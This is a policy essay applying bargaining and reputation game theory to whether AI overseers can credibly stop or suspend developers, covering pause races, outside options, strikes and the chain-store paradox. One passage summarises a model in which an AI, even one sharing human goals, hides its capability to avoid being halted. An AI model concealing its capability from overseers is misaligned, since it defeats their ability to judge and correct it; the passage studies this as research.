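Some politicians want Congress to rule out bailouts of AI companies. Progressive members of the House of Representatives urged it to do so in October, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026). On 19 November Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed's argument that Congress must make clear that no AI company is too big to fail and that taxpayers will not fund a bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026)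 reported four days later that he planned to introduce a resolution to this effect. In *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) put the past year's investment in AI at $1 trillion and warned of a possible financial crisis if companies cannot pay back their investors.

These appeals do not bind Congress, and even if it passed the resolution, a later Congress could still vote for a rescue. Like the father's warning at breakfast, a promise not to rescue is easy to make before anyone has to keep it. This promise is also harder to believe because of the same $1 trillion that makes it seem necessary.

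A bust could also make later stops more expensive. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals, as happened in the railroad industry, unless regulators act first. Customers would then have fewer alternatives if an overseer stopped one of the survivors.

### A leader that pauses while a follower continues

*Agreements Have a Clock* models how quickly a country that pauses would lose its lead. One country starts six months ahead of another. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, so a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

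T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader halts.

The paper assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that copying would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and did no copying would catch up in 4.4 months, so a country that pauses loses its lead sooner if its rival has nearly as much computing power. Better security would help the leader, because halving the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

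In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If the leader instead gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, the chance falls only to 71 percent. All three figures assume that the danger ends when either country completes development, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's systems. If the danger continues until both have finished, a pause with safety research lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

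The effectiveness of the same pause is therefore about 0.64 if the danger ends with the first country to finish, and about 0.05 if it doesn't. In the running example, with a stopping cost of 60, an effectiveness of 0.64 gives a threshold of 9.4 percent. At 0.05, the overseer would allow the project even if it were certain to cause the harm.

A leader that pauses may also lose its lead only temporarily. In one simulation, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, but the leader restarts and still finishes first, at month 39.6. In such a case, being overtaken is a serious loss only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

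If both countries keep to an agreed pause, the leader keeps its lead. But both keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors who need ten months to notice cheating would therefore notice before the follower caught up if it cheated at the start, but not if it cheated a year later. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring as the pause goes on, and in the paper's main example the countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9.

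The leader deters cheating by threatening to end its own pause, and the threat is credible only if what the leader would regain by racing outweighs the extra cost and risk. In the main example, the leader would regain 1.2, which is a 60 percent chance of surviving a race, times half of the control, times a value of 4 for control. Racing adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in risk to everything else the country values, a total of 0.8, so the leader would restart. If the risk of not surviving a race is 80 percent, as in the simulations, the gain falls to 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would then rather keep waiting, and the follower has no reason to fear a restart. In this version, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made a race easier to survive.

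All these numbers are either inputs to the scenario or calculated from those inputs. The paper states that its values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real pause could last.

### Stopping early or late

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in the control of technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Trout calls AI a classic case of this dilemma.

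Suppose that in the running example the risk rises from 5 percent today to 25 percent in a year, while the stopping cost rises to 120 and the effectiveness of stopping falls to 0.3. An overseer that considers only today's risk allows the project. In a year it would lose 250 by allowing the project and 295 by stopping it, so the overseer allows it again. If the overseer had looked ahead, it would have stopped the project at the start and lost only 110.

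But overseers rarely know that a risk will grow. Suppose the risk will either rise to 25 percent or fall to 1 percent. Stopping early is worthwhile only if the overseer thinks the risk has at least a 27 percent chance of rising. Below that, it should allow the project. If the risk then rises, stopping will no longer be worthwhile by the time the overseer finds out.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a related result using a model in which humans and AI bargain over resources in each of two periods. After the first period, humans can either halt the transition to a more capable AI and keep what they have, or bargain again with the stronger AI. They halt if they expect the second bargain to leave them with less, so they have the most reason to halt when the AI will later need them least and have the most bargaining power.

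Some of these halts hurt both sides. They could be avoided if the AI could bind itself in advance to a division that humans would accept. Mohseni argues that such an arrangement is most likely to work if humans make it while they still have leverage.

The model differs somewhat from the case of an overseer and a developer, because its AI has goals of its own and humans who halt it lose only the gains it would have brought. The reasoning still applies if a growing developer gains power over its overseer. The overseer then has the most reason to stop early the projects that it will find hardest to stop later. A developer might avoid an early stop by reducing what the overseer would lose from a later one, for example by paying for a fallback system.

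Developers who expect an early stop also have a reason to hide their progress. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that shares human goals hides its capability if hiding is easy enough, humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common. Similarly, a developer with a safe but powerful system would have a reason to understate its capability if the overseer stopped projects for capability alone. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

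### When the danger grows faster than the dependence

A higher stopping cost doesn't make a threat less credible if the expected harm that a stop would prevent grows faster. Suppose the stopping cost doubles to 120 while the risk rises from 5 to 20 percent and the effectiveness stays at 0.8. A stop would then prevent an expected harm of 160, up from 40. The overseer would now stop a project that it would not have stopped at the beginning, so a developer that had safely ignored the early threats would be wrong to ignore this one.

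*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, rather than finds, that danger grows in this way, with three quarters of the total hazard falling in the last 3 months of an 18-month period of rapid progress. The average monthly hazard in those 3 months is fifteen times the average for the first 15 months. Hospitals and banks are unlikely to become fifteen times as dependent on a system that quickly.

Even when the danger is great, a late stop may not reduce it. The same paper tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule takes effect mostly near the end of the race, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. It raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. A government that believed the model would therefore not impose the rule, even if doing so were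 free.

Governments do sometimes stop an important industry when they are alarmed enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years. Trout notes that such a backlash and a bailout tend to rule each other out, so anyone who expects a disaster to turn governments against AI has less reason to worry about charity hazard.

But Japan acted after the accident. A developer could expect its own overseer to act after a disaster and still treat every threat made before one as a bluff. Fear of a backlash is also a weak restraint on any single company, because its rivals would share the damage to the industry's reputation. US nuclear operators recognised this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

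## Bargaining over safety conditions under the threat of a stop

The overseer and the developer can also negotiate over what the safety conditions are, such as how long outsiders get to test a model or which users may have it first. In the running example, compliance cuts the overseer's expected loss from 50 to 10 and costs the developer 30. Both would gain from a deal in which the developer complies and the overseer gives it something worth between 30 and 40, perhaps a quicker approval. This is true even though the stopping cost of 60 means the threat to stop is not credible. Bargaining theory predicts where in that range they would settle, and how much a stop power would help the overseer.

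### Taking turns to make offers

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the work that grew out of it. In this model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one, after a delay that both dislike.

Suppose the sum is 100 and each round of delay reduces its value by 10 percent. The first party asks for x and offers the other 100 − x. The other could refuse and ask for x itself a round later, which is worth 0.9x today, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.9x. The first party therefore sets 100 − x equal to 0.9x, which gives it about 53, and they agree at once. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, and two equally patient parties get 50 each. If the developer discounts the future at twice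 the overseer's rate, perhaps because it is running out of money, the overseer gets two thirds.

Calling an offer final doesn't help in this model, because the threat to stop bargaining isn't credible.

### Threatening to end the talks

An outside option is what a party gets by ending the bargaining for good. An overseer might end it by revoking a licence with no intention of restoring it. Suppose the two sides would otherwise split a surplus of 100 equally, and a permanent stop is worth 20 to the overseer. The overseer would be giving up 50 to get 20, so the developer can ignore the threat, and the split stays at 50 each. If a stop is worth 60, the overseer would leave rather than accept 50. The developer then has to offer 60, but no more, and keeps 40.

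Under the outside option principle, a threat to leave changes the deal only if leaving is worth more than the share the party already expects. Economists often used to credit a party with the value of its outside option and then split the rest equally. By that method, a stop worth 20 would raise the overseer's share to 60, and one worth 60 would raise it to 80. An overseer that reasoned this way would overestimate its power in both cases.

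Suppose that in the running example, the unsafe project continues while the two sides negotiate. Without a deal, the overseer loses 50 and the developer gains 30. Compliance would make them 10 better off combined. If they share this gain equally, the overseer pays the developer 35 to comply and loses 45 in all. It would lose 70 by stopping the project, so under the principle, its power to stop doesn't affect the payment.

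If the stopping cost were 37, the overseer would lose 47 by stopping and 50 by allowing the project. In the original game, its threat would have been credible, so the developer would have complied without payment. With bargaining, the price stays at 35, because stopping is still worse for the overseer than the 45 it loses under the deal. The price falls only when the stopping cost is below 35, and it then equals the stopping cost. The developer can charge this much because it can answer a threatened stop with an offer slightly better for the overseer than stopping. An overseer would therefore gain by convincing the developer that it never pays for compliance.

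The result depends on the model's assumption that a party can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a market where people make deals by telephone. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that this version has several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side believes that an offer is final. A regulator that has to hear the developer before revoking a licence gives the developer that last chance, so a rule meant to ensure fairness may also weaken the regulator's bargaining position.

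### What people do in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the principle against the older method of dividing what remains after the outside option, and the principle did well by comparison. However, Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied patience, outside options, the chance that bargaining would end and who went first, and their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Behaviour did tend to shift in the predicted direction when these conditions changed, so the theory may predict what strengthens an overseer better than it predicts the exact terms the overseer will get. People also lose deals by bargaining too hard. Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) found that their subjects often failed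 to reach efficient outcomes in a game with an outside option.

An outside option that is too small to change the deal can still be useful against a bluff. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, had people bargain over a sum that shrank by 10 percent each round. Some of their opponents were robots that insisted on 70 percent, and everyone knew how common the robots were. Without outside options, people imitated the robots, hoping the other side would give in, and agreements took longer. When either party could end the talks and leave each with a third of the sum, imitation and delay both fell sharply. A third is too little to matter under the outside option principle, but it is more than the 30 percent that a stubborn opponent would leave.

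An overseer with a weak outside option could use it in the same way against a developer that pretends it cannot concede more. But the participants also ended the talks too often, apparently because some would rather lose money than accept an unequal offer, and this cancelled the benefit of faster agreement. When there were no robots to give people a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent looked like, outside options reduced delay but not imitation.

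### Suspending a project during the talks

An overseer can also suspend a project during negotiations, intending to let it resume once the two sides agree, as in the 18-day negotiation in 2026 over Anthropic's model Fable 5. Because the suspension is meant to be temporary, what each side loses while it lasts matters more than the value of a permanent stop. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein make the same point about wage bargaining during a strike, where the fallback is what the union and the firm each receive while the strike continues.

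Suppose a project produces a surplus of 10 a week when it runs, and during a suspension the overseer loses 2 a week and the developer loses 6. Ending the suspension is then worth 18 a week to the two of them together, because they gain the surplus of 10 and stop losing 8. If they split this equally, each gains 9 a week, so the overseer goes from −2 to 7 and the developer from −6 to 3.

Only the difference between the two losses affects this split. If the overseer lost 12 from a suspension and the developer lost 16, the overseer would still get 7 and the developer 3. If the overseer lost 6 and the developer lost 2, the overseer would get only 3, rather than the 5 it would get if the losses were equal.

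These losses can also change during the talks. Cramton and Tracy's *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* models strikes in which firms hire replacements, strikers find temporary jobs, and stocks or strike funds run out. The wage depends mostly on the long-run losses from the dispute. In the example, suppose everyone knows that the overseer's weekly loss will rise from 2 to 10 once its agencies use up their backup arrangements. If the long-run losses determine the deal, the overseer gets 3 and the developer 7, even though the suspension hurts the developer more at first. A developer can therefore hold out if it expects the overseer's alternatives to run out before its own money does.

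Talks can also collapse without either side choosing to end them, for example when an election removes the officials involved. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish between parties who agree to avoid delay and parties who agree because the talks might break down. If the risk of a breakdown matters more than delay, each side's fallback is what it would get after a breakdown. Suppose a breakdown would leave the overseer with 20 of a surplus of 100 and the developer with nothing. The overseer then gets 60, which is its 20 plus half of the remaining 80. The same 20 was useless as a threat to walk out, but it helps here because the overseer doesn't have to choose the breakdown, so the developer can't dismiss the risk as a bluff.

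### Why an overseer would keep a suspension going

Suspending a project also hurts the overseer. Suppose that before the talks the project ran under old conditions that gave the overseer 3 a week and the developer 7. During a suspension the overseer gets −2 a week, a loss of 5. The new terms would give it 4 a week more than the old ones, so it would recover the loss from each week of suspension in less than two weeks of running under them. The suspension is therefore worthwhile if the overseer expects the developer to agree soon. If it expects the developer to hold out indefinitely, it gains nothing by continuing and should lift the suspension. The developer, meanwhile, should concede if it expects the suspension to last and wait if it doesn't. The two sides' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, whether both expect the developer to concede or both expect the overseer to lift the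 suspension.

Economists found the same thing in models of strikes. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1991) model a union that decides in each period whether to strike or keep working at the old wage while it negotiates. Haller and Holden (1990) developed a similar model in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*. Rubinstein's model usually has a single equilibrium, but these two models have several. In some of them, the union strikes for several periods before settling, although both sides are rational and fully informed.

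If a firm expects a strike and none comes, both sides may start to behave as if the union will never strike, which leaves the union with the old wage. To avoid this, a union may strike even at its own expense. An overseer that lifts a suspension early could lose leverage in the same way, even if nobody has learned anything new about the overseer's costs.

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, generalise this to any game that the parties play while they disagree. One of their examples fits a developer that holds back a risky feature during the talks. Suppose the weekly surplus is 100, and that by holding back the developer loses 20 a week and the overseer gains 60. The overseer can compensate the developer with 20 in its next offer and still gain 40. If both are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the developer holds back whenever the overseer has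 just refused the developer's offer. Refusing then hurts the overseer less, so its share rises from about 50 to about 70. But if the developer lost 110 by holding back and the overseer gained only 90, compensating the developer would take more than the overseer gained. The developer would therefore not hold back, and the two sides would agree at once on the ordinary split of about 50 each.

Economists call the deliberate destruction of value "money burning". *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) connects it with the existence of several equilibria. A suspension burns money, since nobody receives the sales that the developer loses. An overseer that can burn money can punish a poor offer, but it will do so only if it expects a worse deal otherwise. The models show that such threats can be credible, but they don't predict whether a particular developer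 will believe one, because that depends on which equilibrium the two sides expect.

Strikes give some indication of when people use this kind of pressure. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* examines US contract talks in the 1980s and finds that unions struck less when firms were more likely to replace the strikers. It estimates that a ban on replacement workers would have raised the share of negotiations with a strike by 3 percentage points, or about 30 percent. An overseer faces a similar problem when rivals take over the work of a suspended project. The parallel isn't exact, because replacement workers help the firm, whereas rivals usually hurt the suspended developer, which may make the developer more eager to settle.

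### When both sides commit themselves

An overseer might announce that it will accept no less than 70 of a surplus of 100 and make it very hard for itself to back down. The developer might do the same with a demand for 60, perhaps by signing contracts that require it to release the model on a fixed date. Developers have other ways to make stopping them costly, but a contract like this also penalizes them for conceding. The demands add up to 130, so the project stops, although each side would have preferred a compromise.

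Both sides can have a good reason to take this risk. Suppose each can try to commit to demanding 90 out of a surplus of 100, and each attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time. If only one side succeeds, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If neither succeeds, they split the surplus equally, and if both succeed, they get nothing.

| | Other side doesn't try | Other side tries |
|---|---|---|
| You don't try | 50 | 22 |
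| You try | 78 | 25.5 |

The figures are your expected payoffs. Trying is better whatever the other side does, so both try. They clash 49 percent of the time and get 25.5 each on average, about half what they would get if neither tried.

A side that has committed to a demand can usually still back down if it accepts a loss. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, each side makes its demand before learning how much it would lose by backing down. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that talks in this model can end in impasse, and that increasing the loss from backing down doesn't necessarily make impasse less likely. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that when both sides know these losses and can choose whether to back down, commitments typically affect only who gets what. An overseer that commits itself should therefore make sure that the developer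 knows how much the overseer would lose by backing down, and find out how much the developer would lose.

Commitments can also wear off over time. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, show that this leads to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. By contrast, parties who know each other well agree immediately in Dutta's model (*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*), where commitment comes from the cost of conceding.

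People clash less in laboratory experiments than the theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. Rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. When responders could commit in advance to a minimum, the theory predicted that they would demand 10 euros, but they mostly asked for about half. When both players could commit simultaneously, both tended to choose the equal split, and by the late rounds almost no money was lost.

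This may not carry over to AI. An equal split of 12 euros is obvious to everyone, but an overseer that wants six months of testing and a developer that wants none may not regard three months as fair. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment in which responders could choose how costly backing down would be for them. Proposers conceded more when a responder's commitment was too costly to abandon, but responders didn't adjust their own commitments when they learned what the proposer had committed to, which is how two sides end up with incompatible demands.

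### Where AI projects differ from the models

Most of these models assume that both sides want to agree quickly. An overseer worried about safety may welcome a delay, especially if researchers use the time to make the system safer. If a suspension brings the overseer a net gain of 1 a week instead of a loss of 2, its share in the earlier example rises from 7 to 8.5. But the overseer then has less reason to settle at all, and a developer may suspect that no concession will be enough. The overseer's patience also depends on rivals, since a government that fears losing its lead to them may be in more of a hurry than the developer.

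Safety conditions are often harder to divide than money. A company either lets outside testers examine a model before release or it doesn't, and half of a security measure may protect nothing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that, in theory, even small indivisibilities can matter. If two parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each loses less than 1 percent of the dollar's value per round of delay, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this is seldom a problem for money, because a cent is small compared with the loss from delay. It could be a serious problem in a negotiation with only three or four possible outcomes.

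The developer and the overseer also seldom have the same information. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, identifies private information and the inability to make binding agreements as the two main explanations for costly conflicts that a deal could have avoided. Strikes can reveal some private information. In Cramton and Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992), a dispute shows how much a firm is willing to pay. A suspension can similarly show how much the developer is losing. It doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, which is often what the two sides disagree about, since a developer that gives in quickly may just be short of money.

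Binding agreements are difficult because AI systems keep changing. In Busch and Wen's model, an accepted offer fixes the division forever, but conditions that suit one version of an AI system may not suit the next. The overseer then has to bargain again, possibly with a developer that has become harder to stop. If the developer expects the overseer to ask for more each time, it may resist conditions it could easily meet today.

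The deal may also be bad for people outside the negotiation, since the overseer may bear only part of the harm. For example, an overseer might think it a good bargain to accept weaker testing in return for cheap access to a model.

Finally, several companies, agencies or governments may have to agree. With three parties, Rubinstein's prediction no longer holds, and any division can be an equilibrium if a round of delay reduces the value to each of them by no more than half. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare in advance what they will reject. If everyone has to agree, a wasteful outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A government may therefore get more stops that no agency wanted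 if it gives each of several agencies a veto over a model's release than if it lets a majority of them decide.

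## Paying for one stop in order to be believed later

In the running example, an overseer that faces a violation loses 20 more by stopping the project than by allowing it. But the developer will probably build another model, and so will its rivals. Deterring a later violation saves the overseer 40, because it expects to lose 50 from an unsafe project and 10 from a compliant one. Stopping the project is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.5 later violations on average. With ten projects still to come, the stop only has to make each developer a little over five percentage points less likely to proceed unsafely.

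This assumes that later developers learn something from the stop. If they already know everything about the overseer, they have nothing to learn.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a company with branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. In any single town, the chain earns more by sharing than by fighting, but it earns the most if the competitor stays away. It seems sensible to fight in the first few towns to frighten off the later competitors.

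Backward induction gives a different answer. In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor, foreseeing this, opens its shop. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

An overseer that knows it will deal with exactly ten more projects is in the same position. It will allow a violation in the tenth, so it gains nothing by stopping one in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier project, so the overseer never gets the later savings of 40.

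Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how strange it is that the next competitor still expects the chain to share the market even if the chain has fought every competitor so far. The competitor is so sure of the chain's payoffs and reasoning that no evidence can change its mind. Selten saw a disturbing conflict between game theory and plausible behaviour, and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people act. According to Kamiński (2017), the paradox and similar games, together with experiments, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games.

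The unravelling also requires a known last encounter. Milgrom and Roberts show that a threat to fight can be credible if the series never ends, but the theory then also allows many other outcomes.

### A small doubt about the overseer

Two papers published together in 1982 solved the paradox for a finite series by dropping the assumption that everyone is certain about the established company. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, competitors think there is a small chance that the company prefers fighting. In Milgrom and Roberts's paper, competitors allow a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting.

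A tough overseer could be one whose stopping cost is only 30, low enough that it always stops an unsafe project. A soft overseer has the usual stopping cost of 60. The overseer knows which type it is, but developers have to guess.

A soft overseer that allows a violation reveals that it is soft, and every later developer then goes ahead with a violation. If it stops the project, developers remain unsure whether it is soft, because a tough overseer would have done the same. It therefore stops violations early on, when there are many later projects in which to deter them, and allows them towards the end. Developers who foresee this comply in the early periods even if they are almost sure that the overseer is soft.

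Even a small chance that the overseer is tough can make developers comply if enough projects remain. In an example by Kreps and Wilson, one chance in a thousand that the company likes fighting keeps competitors out as long as more than ten encounters remain. In the running example, a developer complies if the chance of a stop is above 30 percent. With one project left, developers must think it at least 30 percent likely that the overseer is tough. With two left, 9 percent is enough, with three, 2.7 percent, and with six, one chance in a thousand.

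An overseer's reputation can deter developers even if they all know its type. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that it can be enough for each to be unsure whether the others know. So if a leaked memo showed that a regulator dreads a shutdown, its reputation might partly survive, as long as no developer could be certain that the others had read the memo.

### A case with two projects

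Suppose two projects remain, and developers think there is a 40 percent chance that the overseer is tough. If a soft overseer allows a violation in the first project, it loses 50, reveals that it is soft, and loses another 50 on the second, for a total of 100. If it stops the first project, it loses 70. Either type would have stopped it, so the second developer still thinks the chance is 40 percent and complies. The overseer then loses only 10 more, for a total of 80. A soft overseer would therefore stop a violation in the first project, and the first developer, expecting this, complies.

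Suppose developers put the chance that the overseer is tough at only 10 percent. If soft overseers always stopped the first violation, the second developer would still put the chance at 10 percent after a stop and would proceed, so the stop would be wasted. If soft overseers never stopped it, a stop would prove that the overseer was tough and the second developer would comply, so a soft overseer would gain 20 by stopping.

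In equilibrium, a soft overseer stops the first violation about 26 percent of the time. Counting both soft and tough overseers, the chance of a stop is one in three. After a stop, the second developer thinks it 30 percent likely that the overseer is tough. At that probability the developer is indifferent between complying and violating, and it complies half the time. This spares the soft overseer an average loss of 20, which equals its loss from making the stop.

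The first developer will risk a 30 percent chance of a stop but faces 33 percent, so it complies, and nobody learns anything about the overseer. The second developer then proceeds, and a soft overseer lets it. Over the two projects, the soft overseer loses 60 instead of 100, without stopping either. If the initial doubt had been 5 percent, the chance of a stop would have been only 17 percent and the first developer would have proceeded.

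### What people do in experiments

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game, with one monopolist facing a different entrant in each of eight periods. In any single period, "strong" monopolists earned more by fighting an entrant and "weak" ones earned more by giving way. A weak monopolist received 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it gave way and 70 if it fought. It lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 for each later entrant it kept out, so a fight raised its total if it deterred, on average, more than about two thirds of an entrant.

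Weak monopolists often fought early entrants, as the theory predicts. They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists, perhaps because players brought their own doubts to the game. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, found something similar in an eight-round lending game where borrowers could build a reputation for repaying. Play roughly matched the theory once the model included a "homemade" belief that about 17 percent of borrowers would repay even when it was against their interest. In the running example, a doubt of that size would deter a developer when two projects remained but not when only one did.

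Jung and colleagues rejected several of the more detailed predictions. Tingley and Walter (2011) report in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* that, in the earlier experiment, half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet given way were still fighting in the next-to-last period.

Tingley and Walter reused the same payoffs but compared series of four and eight entrants. Weak defenders facing eight entrants fought the first one less often than those facing four, even though a longer series should make a reputation more valuable and so lead them to fight more at the start. With eight entrants, the vast majority of first entrants entered, although the theory predicted no entry in the first three periods. Entry then fell, and by the third period defenders who had never given way were deterring some challengers.

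Some defenders took the larger immediate payoff every time. One who learned to fight early wrote afterwards that it "took a while to figure out". In a version without repetition, weak defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably meant to deter later challenges rather than done for its own sake. It worked, in that entrants who saw that a defender had backed down were significantly more likely to challenge that defender.

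The subjects were students playing for less than $30, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to AI companies. But the experiments do cast doubt on the two-project case, where the first developer complies without seeing a stop because it works out what the overseer would do. Real developers may want to see a stop first. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, offer a simpler model of reputation in which some players learn from experience and others "teach" them by accepting poor payoffs early on. A new overseer facing developers who learn from experience should expect to carry out at least one stop at a loss to itself.

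### Where AI differs from the chain store

AI has few leading developers, and an overseer meets the same ones repeatedly. In the basic model of Kreps and Wilson, it makes no difference whether an established company faces one rival many times or many rivals once each. But *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that, in experiments, players with a long series of encounters ahead of them challenged reputation builders significantly more often than players who had only one. A returning player can use what it learns from a challenge, whereas what a one-time player reveals is useful only to others. A company that releases a model every few months therefore has more reason to test an overseer than a start-up with a single product has.

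A repeat developer may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson study a rival that might be the kind that enters even when it is certain to be fought. An AI company might be like this if complying would bankrupt it. Both sides then have a reason to look stubborn, as in a game of chicken. Each round, a soft overseer and an ordinary developer both probably hold out once more, because the first to give in loses for the rest of the series. An overseer that planned to build its reputation quickly can end up in a long and expensive contest.

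The stakes also rise from one model to the next. Suppose every number in the example is ten times larger for the second project. Deterring that violation would save 400, so a stop that costs 20 today is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the violation by more than one in twenty. The second developer knows that even a soft overseer would stop the first project for that reason. If the initial doubt is 10 percent, the developer complies after a stop only one time in twenty, instead of half the time. If it complied more often, every soft overseer would stop the first project, and the developer would learn nothing from a stop.

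The reputation helps even less if the cost of stopping rises faster than the danger. If a tough overseer's cost rises from 30 to 90 while the expected harm that a stop prevents stays at 40, even that overseer will allow the next violation. Having once withdrawn a little-used chatbot is almost no evidence that a regulator would withdraw a system that hospitals depend on.

Changes of government weaken the incentive to build a reputation for stopping projects, because the official who orders a stop takes the blame now and a successor may get most of the benefit. With the numbers of the running example, Kreps and Wilson's model implies that a soft overseer gives way at the first violation if it cares less than a third as much about each project as about the one before. A minister who expects to lose the next election could easily be in that position. The benefit may well outlast the minister,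 though. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) finds, in data on international disputes, that the effects of a country's reputation persist after a new leader takes office. Permanent officials may therefore have more reason than politicians to order a stop.

The hardest case is the final encounter, in which an overseer might face a model so capable that the overseer will have no later chance to stop anything, perhaps because the developer has become too powerful. If everybody knows this, a soft overseer has no reputation left to protect and gives way. A participant in Tingley and Walter's experiment advised weak players to fight until the last period and then acquiesce, because "no one's going to see the results of your action." A reputation built on many minor models could therefore fail on the one that matters most. An overseer worried about that model would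 need something else, such as a binding rule.

In practice, neither side may know which model is the last, which helps the overseer somewhat. In the running example, if a stop would certainly deter a violation in the next project, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a next project is more than 50 percent.

### Violations that pass and stops that end early

In the model of Kreps and Wilson, everyone sees when a rival enters a company's market and how the company responds. If the company fails to fight one entry, all later rivals conclude that it is weak, and nothing it does afterwards changes their minds. Violations of AI safety conditions are harder to identify, because a developer may have tested a model too little or only in an unusual way. An overseer that does nothing may be timid, poorly informed or right not to act. Inaction therefore damages the overseer's reputation less than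 it would in the model, but the damage can add up over repeated cases.

Suppose a strict overseer stops 80 percent of violations and a lenient one stops 20 percent. Developers initially think the two equally likely, so they put the chance that a violation will be stopped at 50 percent. They lower this estimate to 32 percent after seeing one violation go unstopped, and to 24 percent after a second. The developer in the running example complies after the first but not after the second. One stop would then bring the estimate back to 32 percent. The overseer can therefore repair its reputation, although each further violation it let pass would increase the number of stops it needed.

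A stop that the overseer soon lifts is harder to interpret. If the developer fixed the problem, other developers learn that the overseer will stop a project and will lift the stop once the developer complies. The threat works only if they believe both. If the problem remains, they learn that the overseer gave way once its losses mounted. The next developer may then decide to hold out for a few weeks rather than comply.

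Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe the same ambiguity in Syria. The United States did not attack after the Syrian government used chemical weapons, but Syria agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons programme. Some observers thought the United States had backed down, while others thought its threat had worked. An overseer can reduce this confusion by publishing the changes it requires before the stop begins and the changes the developer made when the stop ends.

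Short stops are also weak evidence because the overseer loses little from them. If an overseer loses 5 from a week's suspension, developers learn that it will bear a loss of 5, but they learn little about whether it will bear a loss of 60. The same applies to companies that pause their own training, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026.

### Whether past resolve matters

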